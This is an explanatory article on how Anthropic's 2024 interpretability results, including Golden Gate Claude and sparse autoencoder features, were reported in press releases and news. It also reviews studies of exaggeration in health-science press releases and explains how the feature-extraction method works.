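# Press releases and headlines about AI interpretability results, from Golden Gate Claude onward

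## What counts as an interpretability result, and how does it reach the news?

Interpretability research explains a model's behaviour by examining what happens inside it. Most of it concerns large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers often cannot explain why a model wrote what it did. Interpretability was a small specialty for years before it reached a wider public in May 2024, when Anthropic, which develops Claude, announced that its researchers had examined the internal workings of one of its commercial models.

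*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), a technical paper dated 21 May, reported extracting interpretable features, meaning patterns of internal activity that match concepts a person can name, from the middle layer of the model Claude 3 Sonnet. Its abstract ends by noting that the set of features was incomplete and that the researchers lacked a rigorous way to check whether the features captured what the model computes. Alongside the paper, Anthropic published an article for general readers, *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, which called the work the "first ever detailed look" inside a modern commercial model and gave its limits in the last paragraph before the link to the paper. Later that week, Axios published *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024). Its first sentence narrowed the headline's claim, saying that the researchers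 had mapped "portions" of the model's "mind".

Readers who saw only the headline were told that scientists have a map of a model's brain. They missed the paper's narrower result, that a method for finding features that had worked on small models also works on a large one, and the researchers' view that they were probably "orders of magnitude short" of finding every feature.

### Neurons, activations and features

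A language model predicts the next words of a text. It learns patterns from vast amounts of writing rather than being programmed line by line, as Kevin Roose of the New York Times explained in a story that Deccan Herald reprinted as *AI's black boxes just got a little less mysterious*. The trained model is a network of simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron takes in numbers, combines them and passes one number on. An activation is a number that the model computes internally while processing an input. When researchers describe a neuron as "firing" on a word, they mean that its activation is high there.

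Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* points out that researchers can record every neuron in the network, silence it or stimulate it, and watch what happens. But these recordings are long lists of numbers, which *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes as opaque to a human reader.

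Trying to work out what each neuron in a network is for went badly, because a single neuron can respond to several unrelated things. Anthropic reported that one neuron in a small language model was active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. In an older image model, one neuron fired on both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many neurons and using each neuron for many concepts. Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding*, an information sheet for business customers, compares neurons to letters of the alphabet, most of which mean nothing until they combine into words.

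A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers match to a concept. For Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers broke a layer of 512 neurons in a small model down into more than 4,000 features. They used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. This can be written as x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where x is the list of activations, b is a fixed starting point, each d is the pattern for one feature and each f is how strongly that feature is active. Training penalises both errors in the rewriting and active features, so most of the f's are zero for any given word. For Claude 3 Sonnet, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active at a time, and the sum accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to about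 a third unexplained.

A feature is a pattern found by computation, but its name is a human interpretation and can be wrong. Templeton and colleagues looked for two kinds of evidence that a name fits. The first was specificity, meaning that the concept is present in the text when the feature is active. For a handful of features, they had another model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations each on a scale from 0 to 3. The second was influence on behaviour, which they tested by steering, or raising or lowering a feature while the model runs. Raising a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge made the model bring up the bridge. They had more trouble measuring sensitivity, or how reliably a feature is active when its concept appears. This matters if a feature is to be used as an alarm. When a "deception" feature is inactive, deception may still be occurring. When it is active, the model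 may only be reading about a liar, and the researchers themselves warned that knowing about lies is different from lying.

Features are one of several kinds of interpretability result. Circuit tracing, a method Anthropic announced in March 2025, charts which features influence which others as a model produces an answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained a model to translate activations into English sentences, though they note that the training doesn't directly reward faithful translations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team long pursued a full account of how models work, but over the past year has turned towards work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved.

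### From the paper to the headline

Anthropic publishes its interpretability papers on its own website, the Transformer Circuits Thread, along with much less formal material. In *Circuits Updates* (2024), the team asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting, "rather than a mature paper". A reporter who follows a link to the site has to notice which kind of document they are reading.

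The laboratory post, a plain-language article that a company publishes with a paper, serves as a press release. A social media thread typically condenses it further. For search engines and link previews, Anthropic described its post *A global workspace in language models* (2026) as "Interpretability research on Claude's internal thoughts." The post presents evidence for a small set of internal patterns, each linked to a word, that Claude can report on and use in silent reasoning. Four days later, Martindale (2026) appeared under the headline *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*. The word "thoughts" was Anthropic's, and the headline put it in quotation marks and attributed the claim to the company.

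Some reporters begin work on a story before the result is public. *No One Truly Knows How AI Systems Work* (Perrigo, 2024) appeared in TIME on the day the Claude 3 Sonnet paper was released. It includes remarks from Chris Olah, who led the research, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who likened the method to an MRI scan. It also quotes an Anthropic "summary" of the findings, including a line about a neuron that might fire on semicolons, burritos and the Golden Gate Bridge. That line is not in the public post, so the company apparently gave reporters a separate text. Jacob Andreas, the MIT computer scientist whom the New York Times asked for an outside opinion, had also reviewed a summary of the research. *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'* (Kahn, 2025) covered circuit tracing for Fortune on the day it was announced. Same-day stories are normal in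 technology news, but they leave outside experts little time to read a long technical paper.

News coverage can also confuse the paper with the post. In *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge*, VentureBeat quotes the "first ever detailed look" sentence and credits it to the researchers' new paper, but it comes from the post.

Cutting an article for length can do more damage than careless attribution. Deccan Herald's longer reprint of Roose's article kept Olah's closing cautions that interpretability was far from solved, that the largest models probably hold billions of features, and that finding them all would cost too much for nearly everyone. *Artificial intelligence black boxes just got a little less mysterious*, the shorter version in India's Business Standard, omits them. One sentence had originally put Anthropic's team among the first to apply these techniques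 "to a full-size model", but an editor there, or someone earlier in the chain, cut that phrase, possibly without meaning to exaggerate. The shortened sentence wrongly says the team was among the first to apply the techniques at all, when other groups had already used them on smaller models.

The reporter may not have written the headline. NASW's *Science Writers and Headlines*, an undated note from the American science writers' association, says that a headline writer does it and the science writer has no part in it, which describes practice at print newspapers. Castillo (2025), in *The anatomy of an NPR headline*, found a more mixed practice at the American public broadcaster. On one news desk there, the reporter drafts a headline, the editor may change it, and the two of them settle the wording. Santa Clara University's *Guardrails for News Headlining* (2025) lists search specialists and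 social media editors among the people who write headlines. Castillo observes that a headline has room for about one idea, while the article holds many. The Axios headline left out the word "portions", which appeared in the body of the story.

Most research on exaggerated science news concerns a different route, which starts at a university. *Exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2014) examines 462 press releases that 20 leading British universities issued in 2011. Each release accompanied a peer-reviewed journal article, so outside specialists had vetted the research before the publicity began. Press officers and scientists generally drafted the releases together, and the scientists had to approve them before they went out.

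A company that publishes its own research doesn't have to wait for a journal. Anthropic employs the researchers, hosts the paper, publishes the post and sells the model the paper studies. Its information sheet for businesses describes the same research as a step towards better control, safety and "regulatory readiness". The results are also harder to check because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Templeton and colleagues withheld its size and left the units off some of their plots, partly for competitive reasons. But anyone could read the full paper the day it was released, and the Axios reporter evidently did, since the story quotes the researchers' admission that they had no estimate of how many features exist.

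### Exaggeration as a gap between claim and paper

An exaggeration is a claim in a post or news story that is stronger than the matching claim in the research paper. Sumner and colleagues used a similar definition, which is useful because people can apply it without deciding whether the paper is right. If a paper reports that stress and wine drinking go together, and a newspaper reports that wine causes stress, the newspaper's claim is an exaggeration even if wine does cause stress.

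In the 2024 announcement, the phrase "map a language model's brain" overstates the result, which was a partial set of features from one layer. According to the information sheet, interpretability techniques "promise an audit trail" for how a model arrived at a specific output, but Anthropic acknowledges in its post that having the features does not reveal how the model uses them. The post stays close to the paper on safety. Templeton and colleagues state that they have not shown any feature to be useful for safety, and the post lists this as work still to do.

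News coverage can also claim less than the paper does. The abstract mentions up to 34 million features, while Roose reported roughly 10 million. The lower figure is arguably better, because about 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of ten million tokens (words or pieces of words), which leaves around 12 million that were.

This kind of scoring works poorly for metaphors such as "mind" and "brain", because the paper has no sentence to compare them with. It can also miss the effect of placement. A post that opens with an advance and leaves its caveats (the stated limits on what a result shows) until near the end can match the paper claim for claim and still mislead readers who stop after the second paragraph.

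The larger weakness is that the baseline may itself be inaccurate. Sumner and colleagues use the paper as the standard without assuming it is true, since many journal articles already contain exaggeration. They add that a few papers may be too cautious, in which case a stronger press release could be justified. Both caveats apply at least as much to a paper that a company publishes itself.

A journalist who reported in 2024 that single neurons make little sense was faithful to the research. Templeton and colleagues had found that for 82% of the features they sampled, even the best-matching neuron had a correlation of 0.3 or less, and that random neurons were harder to interpret than random features. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) have since found that neurons in one type of layer describe a model's computation as sparsely as SAE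 features do, and they built a method for tracing circuits directly on those neurons. Sparsity is a different measure from the ones used in 2024, so the earlier comparison may well stand. But reporters drew the general lesson that individual neurons are the wrong place to look, which now seems too strong, and checking their stories against the 2024 paper would not have revealed the problem.

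## What does research on health news show about exaggerated press releases?

Misleading health stories can change what patients do. *Caveats in science-based news stories communicate caution without lowering interest* (Bott, Bratton and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. More patients stopped taking statins, against medical advice, after news coverage of the drugs' side effects. Concern about such effects has led researchers to compare large numbers of health papers with the press releases and news stories about them.

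Some misleading news stories are easy to trace to their source. *Putting medical risk into perspective* describes a study of alcohol whose press release had the sub-headline "The authors suggest there is no safe level of alcohol". Newspapers focused on that line, although it was only weakly connected to the study's results. But one case doesn't show how often this happens, or whether the journalists would have exaggerated anyway.

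### Exaggeration in university press releases

Sumner and colleagues compared 462 press releases from British universities with the journal articles behind them and the 668 national press stories that resulted. Coding one set of paper, release and stories took three to four hours. A second person repeated about a quarter of the coding, and the two coders agreed 91% of the time.

The researchers coded three kinds of claim, including advice. They graded the advice in each text on four levels: no advice, hints, explicit advice to people such as doctors, and explicit advice to the public. A release counted as exaggerated if it reached a higher level than its paper.

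For claims about cause and effect, they used only studies that had found a correlation, such as a higher rate of some disease among people who drink more wine. The wine might cause the disease, the disease might lead people to drink, or something else might cause both. The coders rated each text on a seven-step scale, with "drinking wine increases cancer risk" at the top and weaker phrases such as "linked to" and "might increase" further down. In releases and news stories, they read the title and the first two sentences, where the main claim nearly always appears.

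They also looked for claims about people that rested on research in animals, cells or computer simulations. For example, a release counted as exaggerated if it described an animal study as though it were about pregnant women and the paper did not.

Of the releases that could have contained each kind of exaggeration, 40% exaggerated advice (95% confidence interval 33% to 46%), 33% exaggerated causal claims (26% to 40%) and 36% exaggerated what non-human research meant for people (28% to 46%). A confidence interval is a range of values that fit the data reasonably well, and a wider range means a less precise estimate.

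News stories tended to match the press release. When a release exaggerated a causal claim, 81% of the stories about it did too, compared with 18% when the release claimed no more than the paper did. The figures were 58% and 17% for advice, and 86% and 10% for claims about people.

Sumner and colleagues express these gaps as odds ratios. The odds of an outcome are the share of cases in which it happens divided by the share in which it doesn't. For causal claims, the calculation goes like this:

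- odds of an exaggerated story after an exaggerated release: 0.81 ÷ 0.19 ≈ 4.26
- odds of an exaggerated story after a faithful release: 0.18 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 0.22
- odds ratio: 4.26 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 19.4

The published odds ratio, calculated from unrounded data, is 19.7 (interval 7.6 to 51). Exaggeration was 4.5 times as common after an exaggerated release (81% versus 18%), although the odds ratio is easy to misread as meaning it was 20 times as common. The odds ratio was 6.5 (3.5 to 12) for advice and 56 (15 to 211) for claims about people. The last interval is so wide because it is based on only 115 stories.

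An odds ratio also doesn't show how much of the exaggeration in the news started in press releases, because that depends on how many releases exaggerated too. The paper's figures allow a rough estimate. Exaggerated releases led to 92 of the stories about correlational research, and faithful ones led to 169. Applying each group's rate of exaggeration gives about 75 exaggerated stories from exaggerated releases and 30 from faithful ones. So roughly seven in ten stories with exaggerated causal claims followed an exaggerated release. In the other three in ten, the release was faithful and someone at the news organisation probably added the exaggeration.

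Sumner and colleagues held scientists mostly responsible for exaggerated press releases, because scientists approve them. In a preliminary survey, a surprising number of scientists said their own releases were exaggerated. The researchers also blamed the underlying pressures of competition between universities and reporters' lack of time, and did not want readers simply to shift the blame from journalists to press officers.

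### Journals, and a second look at universities

Two follow-up studies by overlapping teams used nearly the same method. *Exaggerations and Caveats in Press Releases and Health-Related Science News* (Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues, 2016) examined 534 releases that leading journals, including *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*, issued in 2011. *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2019) examined 348 releases from the same 20 universities as the original study, issued in the first halves of 2014 and 2015. This time two people coded every text.

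| Releases | Kind of exaggeration | Share of releases that exaggerated | Exaggerated news after an exaggerated release | Exaggerated news after a faithful release | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 40% | 58% | 17% | 6.5 (3.5 to 12) |
| | Causal claims | 33% | 81% | 18% | 20 (7.6 to 51) |
| | Non-human research | 36% | 86% | 10% | 56 (15 to 211) |
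| Journals, 2011 (Sumner and colleagues) | Advice | 23% | 46% | 25% | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.5) |
| | Causal claims | 21% | 80% | 26% | 11 (3.9 to 30) |
| Universities, 2014–15 (Bratton and colleagues) | Advice | 51% | 49% | 60% | 0.7 (0.3 to 1.5) |
| | Causal claims | 27% | 82% | 16% | 24 (9.0 to 62) |
| | Non-human research | 21% | 72% | 9% | 27 (6.1 to 116) |

In all three samples, about four in five news stories exaggerated causal claims when the press release did, compared with a sixth to a quarter when the release did not.

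The result for advice differed between samples. In the 2014–15 sample, stories were slightly more likely to exaggerate advice when the release had not, a difference that could easily be chance. Bratton and colleagues suspect that the problem was the definition of exaggerated advice. If a study linked chocolate to a lower risk of disease, a responsible press officer might add a warning not to eat too much of it, and the coders would have to count the warning as exaggerated advice. The explanation is reasonable, but they proposed it after seeing the result. It would also cast doubt on the earlier figures for advice, which used much the same definition.

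Press releases about animal research had become more accurate by 2014–15. Bratton and colleagues credit an openness agreement in which many of the universities had promised to mention animal research in their releases. Some of the earlier "exaggeration" apparently came from a wish to keep animal laboratories out of the news.

Exaggeration was less common in journal releases than in university releases, even though researchers usually have less say in journal releases. This fits poorly with some scientists' belief that they restrain the press office. In the 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues also conclude that the press release appears to be the main source of exaggeration in the news. Their figures only partly support this. By the same rough estimate as before, just over half of the news stories with exaggerated causal claims followed a journal release with exaggerated claims. For advice the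 share is about a quarter, because few journal releases contained exaggerated advice and many stories contained exaggerated advice that was not in the release.

Research on a much larger scale suggests that journalists often understate scientific findings, for instance by replacing an exact number with a phrase such as "roughly". Poynter, an American journalism institute, described the work, in which researchers built a computer model to compare hundreds of thousands of papers and news articles. This need not contradict the British results, since a story can be vaguer than the paper about the size of an effect and still be too sure about its cause.

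### Does exaggeration win coverage?

Sumner and colleagues expected exaggerated press releases to get more news coverage, but found no clear evidence that they did. In the 2011 university sample, 57% of releases with exaggerated causal claims led to at least one news story, compared with 50% of those without. For advice the figures were 59% and 52%, and for non-human research 50% and 43%. None of these differences was statistically significant. Among releases that got coverage, the exaggerated ones didn't get significantly more stories each. The universities that exaggerated most also didn't get into the news most often.

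The later studies produced similar results, and Bratton and colleagues conclude that exaggeration appears to bring no benefit in coverage, which is a stronger claim than the data allow. The three British samples contain eight comparisons of coverage between exaggerated and other releases. In seven of them, the exaggerated releases were at least slightly more likely to get coverage, while exaggerated advice in journal releases made coverage clearly less likely. Most of the confidence intervals are wide enough to include a gain of 20 percentage points or more. Bratton and colleagues also report a Dutch study of 129 university releases from 2015, in which exaggerated releases were 1.5 times as likely to get coverage (confidence interval 1.02 to 2.04).

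Exaggeration may well attract some extra attention, but a press release can make the news without it. In the British studies, around half of the releases that didn't exaggerate got coverage.

Having a release at all may matter more. *Regional disparities in US media coverage of archaeology research*, a 2025 study, reports that American media covered 70% of archaeology papers with a release on EurekAlert!, a science news distribution service, but only 22% of those without one. Some of that gap must arise because institutions write releases for the papers they think reporters will want.

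### When the paper already exaggerates

The British studies use the paper as their baseline. Yavchitz, Boutron and colleagues (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Randomized Controlled Trials in Press Releases and News Coverage*, checked the papers themselves for exaggeration too. They searched 70 press releases about randomised trials of medical treatments for "spin", meaning reporting that emphasises the treatment's benefit, intentionally or not. A typical example is ignoring a main result that was not statistically significant and reporting a subgroup of patients who seemed to do better.

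A study of clinical trials and their press releases found spin in the conclusions of 40% of the papers' abstracts and in 47% of the releases. The release contained spin for 26 of the 28 papers with spin in the abstract, but for only 7 of the other 42. Of the 41 trials that received news coverage, 16 had the same spin in the abstract, the release and the news. Spin first appeared in the release for only three, and the news repeated it each time.

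The researchers also asked people to judge each treatment after reading either the full paper or only the press release. Those who read the papers rated 54% of the treatments as beneficial, compared with 79% for those who read only the releases. The sample is small, and two coders working separately agreed only moderately on what counted as spin. Still, the pattern is strong enough to matter to anyone tracing where an exaggeration began.

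Some overstated causal claims also begin in the journal articles themselves. *Causal overstatements reduced in press releases following academic study of health news* (Bratton, Adams and colleagues, 2020) estimated that 40% of 168 peer-reviewed articles based on correlations made causal claims.

### Why a correlation is not enough

The studies so far are correlational, like the research on wine and cancer, so they don't establish that exaggerated releases cause exaggerated news. Some papers may be easy to exaggerate. A press officer may sum up a study of chocolate and heart disease as "chocolate protects the heart", and a journalist who never opens the release may do the same. A scientist who oversells the work to the press office may also oversell it in interviews. In either case, the release and the story would match without one having caused the other.

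Schwartz, Woloshin and colleagues (2012), in *Influence of medical journal press releases on the quality of associated newspaper*, learned more from observational data than most researchers have. They chose 100 articles from five leading medical journals and coded 343 newspaper stories about them for useful information rather than exaggeration. They checked whether each story gave absolute risks (the actual proportion of people affected), whether it mentioned harms and limitations, and whether the journalist had mistaken odds ratios for risk ratios.

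Absolute risks appeared in 53% of news stories when the press release gave them and 9% when it didn't. Harms appeared in 68% of stories when the release mentioned them and 24% when it didn't, and for limitations the figures were 48% and 16%. These comparisons adjust for whether the abstract contained the same information, which partly addresses the concern that some papers are just clearer than others.

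The researchers also traced individual numbers. Of 240 stories that gave a figure for the main result, 62 used a number that was in the release but not in the abstract, and only 17 used one that was in the abstract but not in the release. This is hard to explain unless many reporters were copying from releases. That makes it a good deal more likely that they copied the exaggerations too, though it doesn't prove it.

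Schwartz and colleagues also compared poor releases with no release at all, but this evidence is weaker. Without a release, 20% of stories gave absolute risks, compared with 9% after a release that omitted them. Stories without a release also mentioned harms and limitations more often, though the differences were smaller. The researchers suggest that a poor release might be worse than none, perhaps because reporters who have one look no further. But most of the differences were not statistically significant, and 25 of the 32 journal articles without a release came from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which doesn't issue press releases.

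Caveats show how hard it is to separate cause from selection. For the 2016 study, Sumner and colleagues combined the university and journal samples, for a total of 996 releases and 1,250 stories. Only about one release in seven included a caveat about its advice or causal claims. When a release had a caveat about a causal claim, 46% of the stories included one, compared with 10% when it didn't. These releases were also more likely to make the news (63%, against 47% of the rest). That might be because journalists like caveats, or at least don't mind them. It might equally be because press officers add caveats when they already expect a story to attract attention and want to be careful with it. Sumner and colleagues also suggest that caveats might reach news stories partly because they are rare, and that journalists might start to ignore them if every release had one.

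### A randomised trial

An experiment can separate these possibilities by randomly choosing which releases get the careful wording. In *Claims of causality in health news*, Adams, Challenger and colleagues (2019) ran one with nine British press offices. The offices sent in draft releases on health research shortly before issuing them, and the researchers randomly assigned each of 312 drafts to one of four groups.

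In one group, the researchers suggested changes to the headline and main claim so that the wording matched the evidence, with "may" or "is associated with" for correlational studies and direct causal language for experiments. In another, they suggested a sentence saying whether the study could show cause and effect, such as a warning that an observational study can't prove that wine caused the extra cancers. A third group got both suggestions, and the control group got only a trivial one, such as "drink" for "beverage". The press offices could accept, edit or reject any suggestion. Coders who didn't know which group a release belonged to then analysed 2,257 resulting news stories.

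The fairest test is an intention-to-treat analysis, which compares the groups as randomly assigned, whether or not the press offices followed the suggestions. On this test the effects were small. News headlines matched the evidence in 56% of stories when the researchers had suggested corrections to the release's wording, and in 52% when they hadn't. The difference was statistically significant, but it came entirely from the group that received both suggestions, at 62%. The group that received only the wording changes did no better than the control group. The differences were not significant for the main claims in the text of the stories (62% and 60%) or for explicit statements about cause and effect (15% and 10%).

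Adams and colleagues also compared the releases as the press offices actually issued them, and these differences were much larger:

| In the news | When the release did this | When it did not | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 60% | 32% | 2.4 (1.3 to 4.4) |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 67% | 39% | 2.8 (1.4 to 5.7) |
| Story stated whether the study could show cause | 20% | under 1% | 50 (16 to 156) |

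This second comparison loses the benefit of randomisation, so it is strictly another observational study, though an unusually detailed one. Press offices chose which suggestions to accept, and many had written careful releases without prompting. The careful releases may therefore have differed from the others in ways that also affected the news.

The two analyses differ so much mainly because most releases in the control group were already cautious. Before the trial, fewer than 10% of these offices' releases on observational studies had included an explicit caveat about cause, but more than 30% of the drafts they sent to the trial did. Perhaps the offices took more care because they knew researchers were watching, or offices that volunteer for such a trial were already changing their habits. The offices also rejected many of the suggested changes, including more than half of those for headlines.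 As a result, 82% of the main claims about observational studies were suitably cautious without the intervention and 91% with it, which left little room for an effect on the news.

The trial raised the share of releases with a statement about cause from 17% to 40%, a gain of 23 percentage points. If about a fifth of news stories repeat such a statement and almost none include one otherwise, the share of news stories with one should rise by roughly 5 points. The observed difference was 5 points, 15% against 10%, although both figures are higher than this calculation predicts. The randomised result is about what one would expect if careful releases cause more careful news, so it adds some support for that claim, but it is also compatible with no effect.

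The trial's evidence on coverage is firmer, and it found no sign that caution seriously reduces a release's chances of making the news. When releases were compared by original assignment, 55% made the news whether or not the researchers had set out to correct their claims. For caveats, the figures were 53% with the intervention and 56% without, which was also not a significant difference. Among the releases as issued, 66% of those with an explicit statement about cause made the news, against 52% of those without, though the same selection problem applies to this comparison.

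### Do caveats put readers off?

Even if journalists print a caveat, readers may ignore it or find the story dull because of it. In a classic type of psychology experiment, people read that gas cylinders in a closet caused a fire and are then told that the closet was empty. Many still blame the cylinders. Readers have to make the same kind of correction when a news story ends with a caveat.

Bott and colleagues tested this in four experiments. In part of the first, 164 people recruited online each read nine short science stories based on real press releases. Some stories ended without a caveat, some with a general one (scientists need to do more research) and some with a specific one that also gave the reason. In a story about testosterone and empathy, the specific caveat explained that the task was quite simple and left out other parts of the ability in question. Half the participants judged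 how confident the researchers were in their findings, and the other half judged how interesting the story was.

In the first three experiments, readers thought the researchers were more cautious when a story had a caveat, but they found the story just as interesting and easy to understand. For the fourth, the team set up a mock newsroom and asked journalism students to choose which releases to publish. Neither caveats nor hedged headlines affected the choices, and students who rejected a release rarely gave the caveat as a reason. They cared more about the topic's appeal and the likely size of the audience.

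These experiments remove the selection problem, since the researchers decided which stories had caveats. But the participants were doing a paid task and presumably read to the end, while someone scrolling through the news may never reach the last paragraph. Even a reader who notices that the scientists are cautious may still believe the headline.

Who states the caveat may also matter. SciCommBites' *Hitting the brakes on the hype train* summarises an experiment in which Ratcliffe and Wicke varied whether a news article presented a discovery as certain, and whether its comments came from a scientist involved in the study. Stating uncertainty had little effect on trust. The article became more credible only when the study's own scientists, rather than outsiders, disclosed the study's limits. This is encouraging for researchers who fear losing their audience if they admit a weakness.

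### Changing how institutions write releases

In *Preventing bad reporting on health research*, an editorial accompanying the first study by Sumner and colleagues, the physician and writer Ben Goldacre (2014) argued that existing guidelines had failed because people routinely ignored them. He proposed treating the press release as part of the scientific publication. Each release would name the press officers and scientists responsible for it, so that an exaggeration could hurt their reputations as it would in a paper. Journals would link the release to the paper so that other scientists could see it, not just reporters, and would publish letters and commentary correcting it. Goldacre added that a motivated student could use the study's public data to name the worst offenders, and suggested testing whether a permanent public ranking would change behaviour.

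Some evidence suggests that practice can improve without such measures. Bratton and colleagues (2020) compared releases from the six months after the original paper with releases from the same months a year earlier, using only cases where the journal article had not overstated its result. Causal overstatement fell from 28% of releases (16% to 45%) to 13% (6% to 25%). In the news it fell from 30% to 20%, which was not statistically significant but is close to what the researchers would expect if the releases caused the drop.

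The original paper may have had little to do with the drop, which the researchers acknowledge may be natural fluctuation. The rate was 19% in 2011 by a similar measure, so 2014 could have been an unusually bad year. The researchers were also evaluating the influence of their own work, although they removed the dates from the texts before coding them.

More recent work suggests that press releases still exaggerate. Eagle and Sherry (2026), in *Discordance in causal terminology between scientific papers and subsequent press releases*, studied 61 university and hospital releases about chronic traumatic encephalopathy, a brain disease found in people who have had repeated blows to the head. They scored each causal word from 0 ("associated") to 2 ("causes") and averaged the scores for each text. In 39 cases (64%), the release scored higher than the paper's abstract.

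This method is much cruder than reading the claims. It gives words such as "effect" and "increase" the full 2 points whatever the sentence means, and a short text can get an extreme score from very few listed words. The release with the largest gap contained only one. Eagle and Sherry labelled five releases "severe spin", but they defined severity by distance from the sample's own average, so the label is weak evidence of how misleading those releases were. They didn't look at news stories. Their finding that releases use stronger language than abstracts on average is believable, but their 64% figure can't be compared with the rates in the British studies.

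Outside health, *Communicating astrobiology and the search for life elsewhere* (2025) compares papers, press releases and newspaper articles in a field where speculation is part of the appeal. Papers contained by far the fewest speculations and promises. In five of the categories the researchers coded, fewer than 6% of papers had any. This fits the pattern in health, although speculation that goes beyond the paper isn't always exaggeration. A release may be the right place to explain why a discovery could matter, as long as readers can tell speculation from results.

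*Press release guide for genomic research and medicine*, which a Japanese team published in 2026 after working with members of the public, draws on the British and American studies and is meant for both reporters and the people who write releases. Goldacre thought people would ignore such guidance. His own proposal relies on journals to host the releases and print the corrections, so if an institution publishes its own research, as Anthropic does with its interpretability papers, some other independent body would need to do both.

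## What did Golden Gate Claude demonstrate, and what did the news say?

On Thursday 23 May 2024, two days after publishing *Scaling Monosemanticity* and *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic let the public try the result. For about 24 hours, visitors could chat with Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet that brought up the Golden Gate Bridge in almost every answer.

The chatbot came from one experiment in a long paper that tested whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) could find readable features in a model of commercial size. Eight months earlier, Anthropic's team had used an SAE to find such features in a model with a single layer, but many people doubted that the method would be practical on a much larger model.

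### How the SAE works

Templeton and colleagues recorded activations halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, in the residual stream, a running total that each layer of the model reads from and adds to. The stream is smaller than the layers of neurons that feed it, so training an SAE on it takes less compute. The researchers also expected the middle of the model to hold abstract concepts. When several early layers each supply part of a feature, the parts should add up in the stream by the midpoint, but the method still misses anything later layers supply.

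For each token, the recording is a list of numbers, x. The first half of the SAE, the encoder, turns this list into a strength for each feature:

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

Here eᵢ is a list of learned weights for feature i, and cᵢ is a learned offset. The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. If the total is negative, the strength is zero and the feature is inactive.

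The second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild the original list from the active features, using a pattern d for each one and a fixed starting point b:

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training adjusts the weights, offsets and patterns to make a quantity called the loss as small as possible, averaged over many tokens:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁‖d₁‖ + f₂‖d₂‖ + …)

The double bars stand for the length of a list, so the first term is the squared error in the rebuilt activations. The second term adds a penalty for each active feature in proportion to its strength, and λ, which the researchers set to 5, controls the size of the penalty. The penalty multiplies each strength by the length of its pattern because otherwise the SAE could reduce the penalty by halving every f and doubling every d, without changing the rebuilt activations.

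As a simplified case, suppose one feature, with a pattern of length 1, could account for an amount a of the activations. Using it at strength f leaves an error of (a − f)² and adds a penalty of λf, so the total is lowest when f = a − λ/2. With λ at 5, the best choice is to leave the feature off unless it would contribute more than 2.5, and to set it 2.5 too low when it is on. The penalty is why so few features are active at once, but it also makes the SAE systematically underestimate the ones that are. Templeton and colleagues call this shrinkage, list it among their limitations, and believe it significantly harms performance.

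The loss does not measure whether a person can make sense of a feature. The researchers found that SAEs with a low loss tended to produce interpretable features, but they had no principled way to decide how much accuracy to give up for sparsity, or to tell whether they had chosen a good balance.

### Counting the features

In each of the team's three SAEs, some of the features turned out to be "dead", meaning that they were never active in the test sample. The number of live features follows from the shares in the paper:

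| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Live features |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | about 2% | about 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | about 35% | about 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | about 65% | about 11.7 million |

The largest SAE had eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many live ones.

Even the number of live features isn't a count of the concepts in Claude, because it depends on the size of the SAE and some concepts have no feature at all. A single "San Francisco" feature in the smallest SAE split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Claude 3 Sonnet could name every London borough, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them in the largest SAE. Rare concepts were the least likely to have a feature. The team estimated that a concept appearing once in a billion tokens would need an SAE with roughly a billion live features.

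The news stories mostly reported the number accurately. TIME, Axios and VentureBeat reported "millions", as Anthropic did in its post. GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* made the minor mistake of attributing the New York Times figure of roughly 10 million to Anthropic's blog post, where it doesn't appear. The same article quotes the New York Times interview with Jacob Andreas of MIT, so the reporter probably took the number from the Times too.

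### Raising the bridge feature

Features in an SAE have numbers but no names. The Golden Gate Bridge feature is number 31,164,353 in the largest SAE. To find features worth studying, the researchers usually gave the model a short prompt and looked at which features were most active on a particular word. For "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included the Golden Gate Bridge feature, one for the word "bridge" in several languages, and one for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. They then read the passages, typically 20, on which a feature was most active, with help from labels written by a Claude model.

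Some of the evidence for the feature's name is impressive. The researchers trained the SAE only on text, yet the feature responded to pictures of the bridge. They also tested the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, and the feature was the most active on average in every one.

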